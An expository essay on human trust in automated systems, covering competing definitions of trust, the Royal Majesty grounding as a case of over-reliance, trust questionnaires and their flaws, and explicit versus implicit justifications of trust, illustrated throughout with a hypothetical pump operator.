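# Trust in automated systems: what it is, how it is justified, and how it depends on perceived competence

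## Why people need trust to work with automated systems

Engineers and psychologists study trust in automation to understand how people decide whether to let a machine act for them. They have studied pilots using autopilots, ship's officers using satellite navigation and plant operators using automatic controllers. These people all face much the same problem. The machine can do the job but will sometimes do it badly, and nobody has the time or the knowledge to check everything it does.

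Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Such technology does work that a person would otherwise have to do. An autopilot qualifies, and so does a simple alarm, because it selects which of many readings to bring to someone's attention.

Automation usually keeps a person involved but changes their job from doing the work to overseeing it, which engineers call supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the overseer to the boss of a human staff. The boss gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A human supervisor of machines plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, steps in when necessary and learns from the result. Their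 simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" while the doors are closing automatically. A much more complex example is a nuclear power plant, where electronics trigger the emergency safeguards in an extreme fault and the human operators must then take over.

The supervisor of a complex machine cannot watch everything it does, just as a boss cannot watch every employee all day. Too much happens at once, and even a person with all the information may be unable to take it in before a decision is due. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that an operator who doubts the automation may spend a lot of extra time checking its low-level functions, and past a certain point will prefer to do the task unaided. An operator who verifies every action of the controller saves no work by using it. So operators have to decide how much to depend on the automation while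 their knowledge is incomplete.

According to Lee and See, trust matters less in stable workplaces where written procedures cover most of what can happen. It matters more when the automation is too complex to understand completely and the situation calls for responses that no procedure covers. Lee and See call the one who trusts the trustor, and the person or system being trusted the trustee. Trust only becomes relevant when the trustor needs the trustee for something.

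### The pump operator

An operator in charge of a small plant, where pumps push liquid through a heater, can run the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. This example simplifies a plant that John Lee and Neville Moray simulated for an experiment in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that their participants ran a pasteurisation process with two pumps and a heater, and could put each of the three on automatic or manual control.

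Suppose the controller keeps the flow where it should be on 95 shifts out of 100. Even if nobody has counted, this reliability is part of the controller's *trustworthiness*, the properties that make trusting it appropriate.

The operator has worked only ten shifts with the controller and saw it let the flow drop in two of them, so she would say that it copes about eight times in ten. This judgement is the controller's *perceived competence*. Her estimate is too low, but understandable. If the failures are independent, about one operator in twelve would see at least two in their first ten shifts with this controller.

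Her *trust* is her attitude to handing over the pumps, meaning how far she expects the controller to help her get the batch through when she cannot be sure of it and has something to lose. Trust depends on her estimate but is not the same as it. A colleague who made the same eight-in-ten estimate, but had spent years working with an older controller of the same make, might feel comfortable where she feels uneasy.

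*Reliance* is whether an operator uses the automatic controller, and it can change when her trust does not. Suppose the heater malfunctions and needs all her attention, so she switches the pumps to automatic. Her opinion of the controller hasn't changed, so inferring her trust from a log of switch positions would give the wrong answer that day.

Sheridan and Hennessy stated in 1984 that an operator's behaviour is determined by the trustworthiness she perceives, and that actual trustworthiness has no direct effect. They did not separate her judgement that a system is trustworthy from her trust in it, and much later writing doesn't either. Experiments support the distinction between trust and reliance. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes research with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation once a fault had made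 the process too much to manage by hand. Lee and See mention the opposite situation, in which an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to engage it, or finds that setting it up isn't worth the effort.

In practice, operators can also do more than turn automation on or off. Balfe and colleagues observed railway signallers in Britain using a system called Automatic Route Setting, which uses the timetable to set routes for trains. The signaller can set a route before the system does, disable the automation on one stretch of track, or turn it off entirely. Signallers often intervene briefly, but they seldom turn the system off except in extreme disruption. The system does not indicate which route it will set next, so the signaller has to decide from experience when to let it run. Lee and See concede that reliance comes in degrees, but treat it as on or off to make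 the errors easier to discuss.

### Misuse and disuse

Those errors go in two directions. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people left in it. The pump operator misuses her controller if she lets it run a start-up it cannot handle, and disuses it if she runs the pumps by hand for a year when it would have done the work as well or better. An observer cannot distinguish either error from sensible behaviour just by watching her, because whether she should use the controller depends on how well it works. For the same reason, Balfe and colleagues seem a little quick to class the signallers' interventions as disuse, since some of them may have corrected a poor choice by the machine.

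Lee and See's example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its satellite navigation (GPS) receiver separated at the connection. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculates position from heading and speed alone and so does not account for sideways drift from wind and current. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch and kept steering by these positions as if they came from satellites. Wind and sea carried the ship to the west-south-west, and on the evening of 10 June it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought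 they were. None of the 1,509 people on board were killed or injured, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The crew had plenty of time to notice the error. Lee and See say the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, while the NTSB says the error went undetected for more than 34. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the screen. They also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position diverged. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions were practically identical and the alarm stayed silent. The ship carried a second, independent radio-navigation receiver. It showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the investigators found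 no sign that it had malfunctioned on the voyage, but nobody systematically compared the two receivers. Towards the end, the lookouts reported red lights off the port side, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

The NTSB suggested that, because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, the officers may have come to believe they no longer needed to check it against a second source. By the end they were, in the NTSB's phrase, "sailing the map display". In terms of the pump example, the navigation system became untrustworthy within about an hour of leaving port, but the officers still judged it trustworthy and relied on it because of its years of good service.

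The accident illustrates misuse well but is weaker evidence about trust. The NTSB faulted the cruise line for the officers' training, the equipment for its design, and the second officer, who had told the captain that he had seen a buoy when he had not. The receiver stood in the chart room, away from the main console, and its own audible warning lasted one second. Also, nobody measured how much the officers trusted their instruments. We can only infer from their actions that they trusted them too much, and the same kind of inference is wrong in the case of the pump operator on Tuesday.

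Lee and See illustrate disuse with Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computers in the workplace, in which some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought. According to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of her book, Zuboff looked at three paper mills among other businesses, and the pulp-mill operators she met had skills that had taken years to develop. Two other findings that Lee and See take from Zuboff suggest that inexperience with computers may explain the refusal. Operators who had already used computer systems trusted and accepted the new ones more readily, and trust tended to begin with trial and error, followed by understanding and finally a kind of faith. Operators who reject a controller early miss the trial and error through which trust could develop.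 Sheridan and Hennessy thought a novice's distrust of a new system was usually appropriate, at least in part because novices are unreliable themselves. Lee and See give no figures for how well the mill controllers performed, so calling this disuse relies on their judgment that the controllers were worth using.

Disuse can also come from long experience. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and blame designers who forget the rarity of the events an alarm is meant to detect. Suppose a pump's flow alarm catches every real fault and goes off wrongly in only one fault-free hour out of a hundred. If a real fault occurs once in a thousand hours, the operator will still hear about ten false alarms for every true one. She will probably start to ignore the alarm, which is reasonable given her experience, but she will then miss the real fault when it comes.

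### How the question arose

Lee and See credit Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the idea that trust may govern people's use of machines as it governs their dealings with each other. Sheridan argued this in 1975, and again with Robert Hennessy in 1984. The 1984 text came out of a two-day meeting of nine specialists in Sarasota, Florida, and has only a couple of pages on trust. Much of that discussion is a list of questions an operator might have, such as whether she can believe the warning indicators, whether the emergency system will work if she needs it, and what happens if maintenance has to wait.

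Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to be wary of a new system, but they cite a 1982 study by Wood in which relatively inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer algorithm even though evidence was readily available that they could do it better and faster themselves. The two editors had no theory of trust in supervisory control and wanted research that would lead to one.

From 1987, Bonnie Muir adapted psychologists' work on trust between people into a model of trust in machines, which she later tested with Neville Moray. Their 1996 paper, *Trust in automation. Part II*, reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated plant. The operators' reported trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was.

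Muir's result provides the subject's central claim, but it leaves three questions open. The first is what trust is, since researchers have used the word to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. The second is what justifies trust. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have cited three and a half years of good service, which was a real reason for trust but not a sufficient one. The third is how trust follows from a judgement of competence, including how people form that judgement, what makes them revise it, and how much of their trust it accounts for.

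## Competing definitions of trust in automation

Psychologists and sociologists had several definitions of trust before engineers began to apply the word to machines. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna wrote theirs in 1985 for a study of close relationships, and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wrote theirs in 1995 for work on organisations. Researchers on automation borrowed these definitions, so two studies of "trust in automation" may be about different things. Lee and See quote many of the influential definitions in their review. These definitions differ mainly in whether they describe trust as an expectation, an attitude, a willingness or an act.

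### Expectation, attitude, willingness and act

In 1967, Rotter defined trust as the expectancy that "the word, promise or written communication of another can be relied upon". Rempel and colleagues linked it to the "subjective probability" that a person assigns to future events. In 1983, Barber described two expectations, one of "technically competent role performance" and the other that people with a duty to us will put our interests before their own. The expectation of competence applies easily to a pump controller, but the expectation about duty does not, because a controller has no interests of its own. Rotter's definition might suit an alarm, which gives the operator information, but it is harder to apply to a controller, which makes no promises.

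Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Lee and See group attitudes and expectations together, which is a little confusing because the framework they later use separates the two.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", based on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. Trust here is the readiness to take the risk, and the expectation is a ground for it. Lee and See call this the most widely accepted definition, and they found 203 citations of it by April 2003.

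Other writers, including Deutsch in 1960, identify trust with what people do or with the vulnerable position their actions put them in. Kramer, in 1999, described "a state of perceived vulnerability or risk" that comes from uncertainty about the motives and intentions of people one depends on. Lee and See class this with the behavioural definitions because people get into such states by acting. The classification is awkward because "perceived" vulnerability depends partly on what the trustor thinks.

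### How beliefs lead to behaviour

Lee and See sort the definitions using a framework that the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein published in 1975 and 1980 to explain people's behaviour. In this framework, beliefs come from experience and available information. An attitude is an "affective evaluation" of those beliefs, meaning how a person feels about something given what they believe. Attitudes lead to intentions, which lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

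The pump operator goes through these steps in a normal shift. She believes that the controller copes about eight times in ten. She feels fairly comfortable, or fairly uneasy, about leaving the pumps to it. She decides to switch them to automatic once the batch is under way, and then she does so. Each step also depends on something other than the previous step. Her decision depends partly on how well she thinks she can run the pumps herself, and whether she carries it out depends on whether she has a spare moment from tending the heater.

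Rotter, Rempel and Barber treat trust as a belief, Lee and See treat it as an attitude, and Mayer and colleagues treat it as an intention. Deutsch treats it as a behaviour, and Kramer treats it as a state that results from behaviour.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude for a practical reason. Researchers who call the intention or the act "trust" will mix up the effects of trust with those of workload, self-confidence and the operator's grasp of the situation. The operator who handed over the pumps because of the faulty heater would then seem to have suddenly begun to trust the controller. This is a good argument against defining trust as an intention or an act, but not against defining it as a belief. The argument against belief-based definitions is that people with the same belief can feel differently. The operator and her colleague, for example, both put the controller at eight in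 ten but are not equally at ease with it.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, argue that Lee and See disagree with Mayer and colleagues only about whether "trust" should name an attitude or an intention. A driver may say that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, which expresses an attitude, and then stay on her usual road, which expresses an intention. Both sides accept that the attitude guides the intention, along with other considerations such as perceived risk. Wisniewski and colleagues therefore call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the intention.

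The new label "perceived trustworthiness" sounds like a judgement about the system, so it obscures the feeling that distinguished an attitude from a belief. The choice of definition also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose an operator judges the controller correctly but underrates her own skill, and hands over pumps that she would have run better herself. Her trust is appropriate in Lee and See's terms, because it matches what the controller can do, but in Wisniewski and colleagues' terms she has trusted inappropriately, because she made the wrong decision.

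### The busy operator and the operator with no choice

Suppose the operator trusts the controller and means to use it, but the flow begins to surge and she runs the pumps by hand because she doesn't have time to set the controller up. She has the belief, the attitude and the willingness, but defining trust as behaviour implies that she does not trust the controller.

Suppose that the manual controls fail in the middle of a batch. The operator thinks the controller will probably let the flow drop, but she is certain to lose the batch without it, so she switches it on. She has neither a favourable expectation nor a favourable attitude, yet by a behavioural definition she trusts the controller. If trust is a state of perceived vulnerability, as Kramer words it, she even seems to trust the controller more than an operator who thinks it is excellent, because she feels more exposed.

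She is grudgingly willing to be vulnerable to the controller, but not because she expects it to do its job. Mayer and colleagues' full definition requires that expectation, so under it she does not trust the controller. She does if a researcher shortens the definition to "willingness to be vulnerable". Wisniewski and colleagues' model also appears to count her as trusting the controller, because their trustor compares the likely outcome of using the system with the likely outcome of doing without it.

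| Definition of trust | Place in the chain | Trusts the controller, has no time to use it | Distrusts the controller, has no alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation (Rotter, Rempel, Barber) | Belief | Trust | No trust |
| Attitude (Lee and See) | Attitude | Trust | No trust |
| Willingness (Mayer and colleagues) | Intention | Trust | No trust, unless one drops the expectation |
| Act (Deutsch) | Behaviour | No trust | Trust |
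| State of perceived risk (Kramer) | Result of behaviour | No trust | Trust |

Like the operator with no choice, many people rely on systems they don't trust. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, points to people who accept unreasonable privacy policies because they find the apps and websites too useful to give up. They know that the company may share their data, and they use the service without trusting it. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, similarly observe that many programmers use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust. A behavioural definition would count all these people as trusting users, which seems reason enough to reject it. Its defenders could reply that behaviour is the only part of the chain an observer can see, but researchers can record behaviour without calling it trust.

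### The objection that machines can only be relied on

Some philosophers would say that neither operator trusts the controller, because nobody can trust a machine. The argument usually starts from *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Baier holds that we trust people when we rely on their good will towards us. We can also rely on people without trusting them, by counting on their habits, fears or greed. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes, and gives the example of a food shop after someone has poisoned goods on the shelves. Customers may have to go on buying there, and may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

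The difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Baier's first attempt at a definition is that to trust people is to accept that they could harm us through ill will or a lack of good will, but not expect them to.

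The operator relies on the pump controller much as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. She can depend on it and be disappointed by it, but on Baier's account she cannot trust it, because it has no will. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this reasoning to medicine, arguing that an AI system, unlike a clinician, has no good will towards patients and no motive to act in their interests. Russell Hardin's rival account also rules out trust in machines. For Hardin, to trust someone is to believe that they count your interests among their own, and a machine has no interests.

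In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue from sociology that trust between people is a mutual commitment. It lets each party make claims on the other, exposes the trustor to betrayal, and involves the trustor giving up some of their own judgement to the trustee. A robot meets none of these conditions, so a sociologist could conclude that robotics researchers who say they study trust are studying something else.

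The dispute has also been political. Baltes and colleagues recount that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. He feared that companies would use the phrase for ethics washing, which means trying to look ethical without changing what they do.

The objection rests on the claim that trust requires good will, which philosophers have attacked for reasons unrelated to machines. *Contextual Trust* (2023) discusses the confidence trickster objection: a con artist relies on his victim's good will but does not trust him, so trust must involve more than relying on good will. This is a fair point against Baier, but it does not support the view that machines can be trusted, because it only adds to what trust requires. Karen Jones's revised account is harder for machines to satisfy, because a controller has no thoughts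 about being trusted. Jones holds that the trustor must be optimistic about the trustee's good will and competence, and must expect the trustee to respond favourably to the thought of being trusted.

Other replies appeal to the user's experience. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people can know an assistant is not a moral agent and still experience the relationship as one of trust, because the assistant appears to them as a moral agent. Wacquez and colleagues similarly cite studies in which people reacted to a robot's failures much as they would to a person's breach of trust, and they suggest thinking of trust more broadly, as an unreflective way of engaging with the world. These replies explain why psychologists have something to study, but they don't answer the philosophers' objection, because they don't show that a user who feels betrayed by a machine is right to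 feel that way.

Another reply is that people trust those behind the machine. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. The pump operator relies on the controller to hold the flow and trusts its makers not to have hidden a known fault. If they did hide one, the betrayal is theirs and not the controller's. This seems the best of the replies, although it concedes the objectors' point about the machine itself.

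*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that most writers regard AI systems as more than simple artefacts, so trusting one for medical advice could mean more than relying on a boat to stay afloat. That may be so, and advice is closer to Rotter's "word" than buoyancy is, but even a very complicated system can lack good will.

Part of the disagreement arises because engineers and philosophers use the word "reliance" differently. Engineers use it for an act, such as leaving the pumps on automatic. When Baier says that we rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, she includes the expectation behind the act. So a philosopher who says that the operator "merely relies" on the controller can still accept that she has everything Lee and See call trust, which is a favourable attitude under uncertainty, with something at stake. The philosophers' distinction between reliance and trust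 roughly matches Barber's two expectations. People can expect competence from a machine, but they can expect a duty of care only from its makers and owners. The philosophers' objection is a good reason to be careful with words like "betrayal", but it doesn't change the psychological questions.

### Trust and confidence

Ordinary speakers and many researchers use "trust" and "confidence" interchangeably. *Trust vs. Confidence* (Adams, 2005), a paper for Canada's defence research agency, tried to separate them. In research on decision-making, confidence is a person's degree of belief in a particular hypothesis. Experimenters might ask people whether two lines are parallel and then how sure they are of their answer. The question is about something specific, people answer it from the evidence in front of them, and being wrong does them no harm.

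For Adams, trust is distinctive in that the trustor has something at stake and depends on the trustee. The trustor also draws on feelings and motives as well as frequencies, and looks beyond the trustee's record to ask why it behaved as it did and what it is like in general. Adams takes the point about stakes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that trust, unlike confidence, requires people to recognise and accept a risk.

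Two people can therefore be equally confident even though only one of them is in a position to trust. An engineer at head office who reads the controller's logs and the operator on duty may both be 80 per cent sure that the controller will hold the flow tonight, but only the operator will have to answer for the batch. Rempel's "subjective probability", taken alone, describes both of them, so on Adams's view it describes confidence rather than trust.

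Adams rejects the common idea that confidence comes from reason and trust from faith. People can begin to trust by watching what someone does and expecting more of the same, which is as reasonable as any confidence judgement. They rely on faith only when they go beyond what they have seen. She also disagrees with the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who held that we can have confidence in a bridge but can trust only people. Adams thinks it makes sense to speak of trust in automation, as long as the attitude involves more than base rates.

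The distinction between trust and confidence is less firm than Adams suggests. Her own definition of trust includes "positive confident expectations". She also writes that confidence depends on the amount of evidence, while trust depends on its importance as well, but the published text still contains a drafting note in capitals about this contrast: "NOT SURE THAT I AGREE WITH THIS". The best test for separating the two is whether the person has something at stake, which agrees with Lee and See, who included vulnerability in their definition of trust.

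### Trust that a system will keep a contract

All the definitions so far allow someone to say "I trust this system" without saying what they trust it to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) want to rule this out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They begin with a simple account of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. Then they ask what this belief means when B is an AI system.

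One objection to defining trust as the user's belief that a system is usually correct involves a two-class model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A user could still trust this model on some kinds of case if an explanation of its workings revealed that it does much better on those than on others. Suppose a credit-scoring model correctly classifies 90 per cent of applicants with long credit histories and 10 per cent of those without, and that the groups are equally large. Its overall accuracy is 50 per cent, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can accept its verdicts on the first group, reverse them on the second, and be right nine times in ten.

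The model hasn't improved, but the officer can now tell when it will be right. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. They argue that all trust between people and AI is "contractual", a term they take from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. To trust a system in this sense is to believe that it will keep to a particular contract. Correctness is one such contract, while others might cover privacy, fairness or resistance to attack, and they suggest taking a list from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. A contract also has a context. For example, a medical classifier may keep to its contract for patients like those in its training data but not for others.

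Users need not have a contract consciously in mind, but anyone who discusses or studies their trust must state it. The question "Does the operator trust the controller?" is therefore incomplete, because she may trust it to hold a steady flow but not to manage a start-up. Baier had proposed something similar for people, where A trusts B with some valued thing C, such as a child or a secret. For Jacovi and colleagues, the word "contract" has the further advantage of implying that the developer has an obligation to the user. This brings a responsible person back into the account, much as the duality of trust does.

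The account by Jacovi and colleagues has gaps. It is limited to systems that users credit with intentions, so a plain pump controller may fall outside it. It also defines distrust as refusing to be vulnerable because one believes the other may not act in one's interest. The operator with no alternative has this belief but does not refuse, so by this definition she neither trusts nor distrusts the controller, although she would say she distrusts it. Stating the contract also does not make the trust sensible. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that a person's belief that a system will keep its contract can be unrelated to how trustworthy the system is.

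### Questionnaires and other measures

How researchers define trust affects how they measure it, since those who see it as an attitude will ask people about it and those who see it as behaviour will watch what people do. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures in use. Most are questionnaires or records of behaviour, and a few are physiological, such as heart rate and eye movements.

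The best-known questionnaire on trust in automation has twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 to 7. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) wanted to base it on how people use the word "trust", not on a theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped to produce a list of 96 words connected with trust. Then 120 other students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some had trust between people in mind, some trust in automated systems, and some trust in general. In a third study, participants compared words in pairs. The researchers then grouped the words into clusters and used these to write the twelve statements.

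The average ratings for trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about –0.95 for automated systems. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust lie at two ends of one scale. That conclusion is too strong, because the correlation is across the words that students rated, and each student rated them for either trust or distrust. The correlation shows that "trust" and "distrust" are opposites in meaning, but it doesn't rule out an operator having some of each towards the same machine, such as trusting its arithmetic and distrusting its sensors.

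Later evidence is mixed. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two studies, each with 270 Americans who read short descriptions of AI applications, such as a self-driving car and a virtual assistant, but did not use them. In the first study, answers to the distrust statements and the trust statements formed two roughly separate groups, as earlier analyses had also found. Trust and distrust may therefore be separate, or people may just answer negative statements differently from positive ones. The scale otherwise did well. People in the first study gave much higher scores to systems described as performing well than to those described as performing badly. In both studies the scores, together with the other predictors, explained over 70 per cent of the variation in how far people said they intended to use the system. In Ajzen and Fishbein's terms, this links an attitude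 to a stated intention.

The scale is popular, but expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, complain that Jian and colleagues never reported how they turned words into statements. The reviewers also say it is unclear whether Jian and colleagues tested the statements at all. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined whether the scale biases people's answers, and Kohn and colleagues list a positive bias among its known weaknesses.

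Madsen and Gregor's 2000 questionnaire, written for computerised decision aids, reflects a broader idea of trust. According to Kohn and colleagues, it has 25 statements, five for each of five facets: how understandable, technically competent and reliable the system seems, how attached the user is to it, and how much faith they have in it. The first three are beliefs about the system, while attachment and faith come closer to the attitude Lee and See describe. Researchers often average all 25 answers into one score, which can hide this difference. On a scale of 1 to 7, someone who gives the three beliefs a 6 but attachment and faith a 1 averages 4, the same as someone who answers 4 throughout.

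Some questionnaires don't measure trust as they define it. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reviews a scale that defines trust as "the attitude of a user to be willing to be vulnerable", which combines Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude with Mayer's definition of it as a willingness to be vulnerable. The reviewers judged that the scale's statements do not capture trust in this sense.

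The behavioural measures in Kohn and colleagues' review include how often people follow a system's advice, leave it in control, hand it a task, take over from it or check its work. Another measure is a game in which people stake money on their partner. These measures are easy to record and need not interrupt the task, but Kohn and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, they capture risk-taking rather than trust. For example, if trust were judged from a log of switch positions, a busy operator would appear distrustful and an operator with no choice would appear trusting.

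Even speed can be hard to interpret. Researchers read quick acceptance of a system's advice as a sign of trust, because it suggests the person saw no need to think it over. They also read a slow reaction to an alarm as a sign of trust, because it suggests the person had stopped paying attention. Both readings are plausible, but they depend on assumptions about the person's state of mind, which is what researchers are trying to measure.

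### How loosely researchers use the word

Kohn and colleagues found that the most common measure of trust is one that researchers create for their own study, often a single question such as "To what degree do you trust this system?" Participants decide for themselves what "trust" means, and researchers don't record which definition they use.

Recent reviews suggest that the use of established trust models varies a lot between fields. Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 articles published in leading software engineering conferences and journals between 2022 and 2024, and found 58 mentioning trust in the title or abstract. Only three defined it, and only one used an established model, Lee and See's. In a separate sample of 24 information systems papers, 20 drew on existing trust models. Baltes and colleagues say their samples from different fields were not exhaustive, but the gap is so wide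 that a larger search would probably not close it.

Baltes and colleagues mainly criticize research on AI coding assistants, some of it by employees of companies that sell them. Several of these studies measure trust by the share of suggestions that programmers accept. But a programmer may accept a suggestion because she is in a hurry, or because she expects the team's automated tests to catch any mistake. In the second case, she trusts the tests more than the assistant. Baltes and colleagues oversimplify a little when they write that philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude, because they build their own recommendations on Mayer and colleagues, who defined it as a willingness.

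Research on robots has similar problems. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found that 20.6 per cent of the papers it reviewed used validated tools to measure trust, and 23.5 per cent combined several kinds of measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish "perceived" trust, which people report, from "demonstrated" trust, which they show by their actions. "Demonstrated" trust is the behavioural definition under another name. They also note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, which is a good reason to drop the term "demonstrated trust".

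New questionnaires keep appearing, and they define trust differently. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists several. One from 2021 divides trust in conversational AI into competence, benevolence and integrity. Another, by Rafikova and Voronin (2026), has eight parts, including attachment, faith and the credibility of institutions. Someone who admires a chatbot's answers but dislikes the company behind it could score quite differently on the two.

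Researchers also alter the scales they borrow. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines changes to Jian and colleagues' scale, warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily spoil it. Akyurt (2026), in *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 63 studies published between 2023 and 2026 and recorded whether the researchers in each had kept all the original statements and whether they had reworded any. Even a reasonable change can affect the scores. A researcher studying pump controllers, for example, might reasonably drop "The system is deceptive" because deception hardly applies to a controller. But Jian and colleagues' scale counts disagreement with that statement as trust, so an operator who firmly disagrees with it and is lukewarm about everything else will appear to trust her controller less than she would have on the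 full scale.

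## Explicit and implicit justifications of trust

Two operators can give the same answers on a trust questionnaire for different reasons. Suppose the day operator and the night operator at the pump plant both rate their trust in the controller at 6 out of 7. When their manager asks why, the day operator opens the log, which shows that the controller held the flow on 95 of the last 100 shifts. The night operator, who has worked beside the controller for years, says it feels right.

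The day operator has an *explicit justification*, meaning grounds that she can state and other people can check. The night operator's justification is *implicit*, meaning he has not put it into words or reasoned it through. His trust may come from familiarity or from the sound of the pumps. Most people probably have both kinds of justification. The day operator is also used to the controller, and the night operator could say something about its record if the manager pressed him.

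"Explicit justification" and "implicit justification" are not standard terms in research on automation. The nearest published wording comes from Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, who writes of implicit and explicit "assurances". An assurance is any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust, such as a robot vehicle's report of its chance of completing a mission. Israelsen classifies what the machine gives the user, while the distinction here concerns what the user can state. For example, an operator who says "I trust it because the pumps are running evenly" has given an explicit justification, even though the pumps' even hum is an implicit assurance.

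Psychologists use similar pairs of terms, such as deliberate and intuitive trust, or explicit and implicit attitudes. These pairs correspond only roughly to explicit and implicit justifications, because people can often report an attitude without knowing where it came from.

### Causes of trust and grounds for it

A manager who asks "Why do you trust it?" may want to know what caused the operator's trust or whether the trust is warranted, and the answers can differ. If the day operator came to like the controller before she read the log, the log gives her a good ground for trust but did not cause it. The night operator may have learned over the years how the pumps sound before the flow drops, which is a good ground for trust though he has never stated it.

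Some reasons to trust a system are not grounds for believing it will work. If the plant would save money if everyone trusted the controller, as the manager says, operators have a reason to want to trust it, but the savings have no bearing on whether the flow will hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing trust between people, raises the possibility that nobody can decide to trust another person without any evidence that the person is trustworthy. If the same is true of machines, operators who are ordered to use the controller cannot decide to trust it just because the manager tells them to.

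Jacovi and colleagues connect the two questions by defining a person's trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Making the system better or worse would then change the trust. In their example, a developer with a large budget can afford both an accurate model and an attractive interface. Users who trust the model because of the interface would still trust it if its predictions got worse, so their trust is unwarranted even though the model is accurate.

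By this definition, a justification can be sound or worthless whether it is explicit or implicit. An operator might justify her trust in a controller by quoting the success rate in the manufacturer's brochure. If the manufacturer would have printed the same figure for a bad controller, her trust is unwarranted, even though she can state her reason clearly.

Jacovi and colleagues also propose a test in which researchers measure people's trust, change how well the system works, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust is warranted. The test is a good idea, but one of its two weaknesses is that it can miss trust that responds slowly. The day operator's trust depends on how well the controller works, but she judges that from a log covering months. If researchers degrade the controller at noon and question her at one o'clock, she will report no change.

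The other weakness is that trust can respond to a system's quality and still be far too high. An operator might expect success 99 times in 100 when the controller manages 95, and 90 times in 100 when it manages 60. Her trust falls when the controller gets worse, so it passes the test, but she would still hand over the pumps to a bad controller. Jacovi and colleagues note that some writers call warranted trust "calibrated", but this case suggests that warranted and calibrated trust are different. Lee and See distinguish the two, using "calibration" for the match between trust and capability, and "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse performance.

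### Trust as an argument

Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed in 1998 that a person's trust in a decision aid is a kind of argument. According to Wang and Pinto's *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), the 1998 model treats trust qualitatively as a "context-specific" argument about how the system will perform, and quantitatively as a probability that the system's actions are correct, given the system and the situation.

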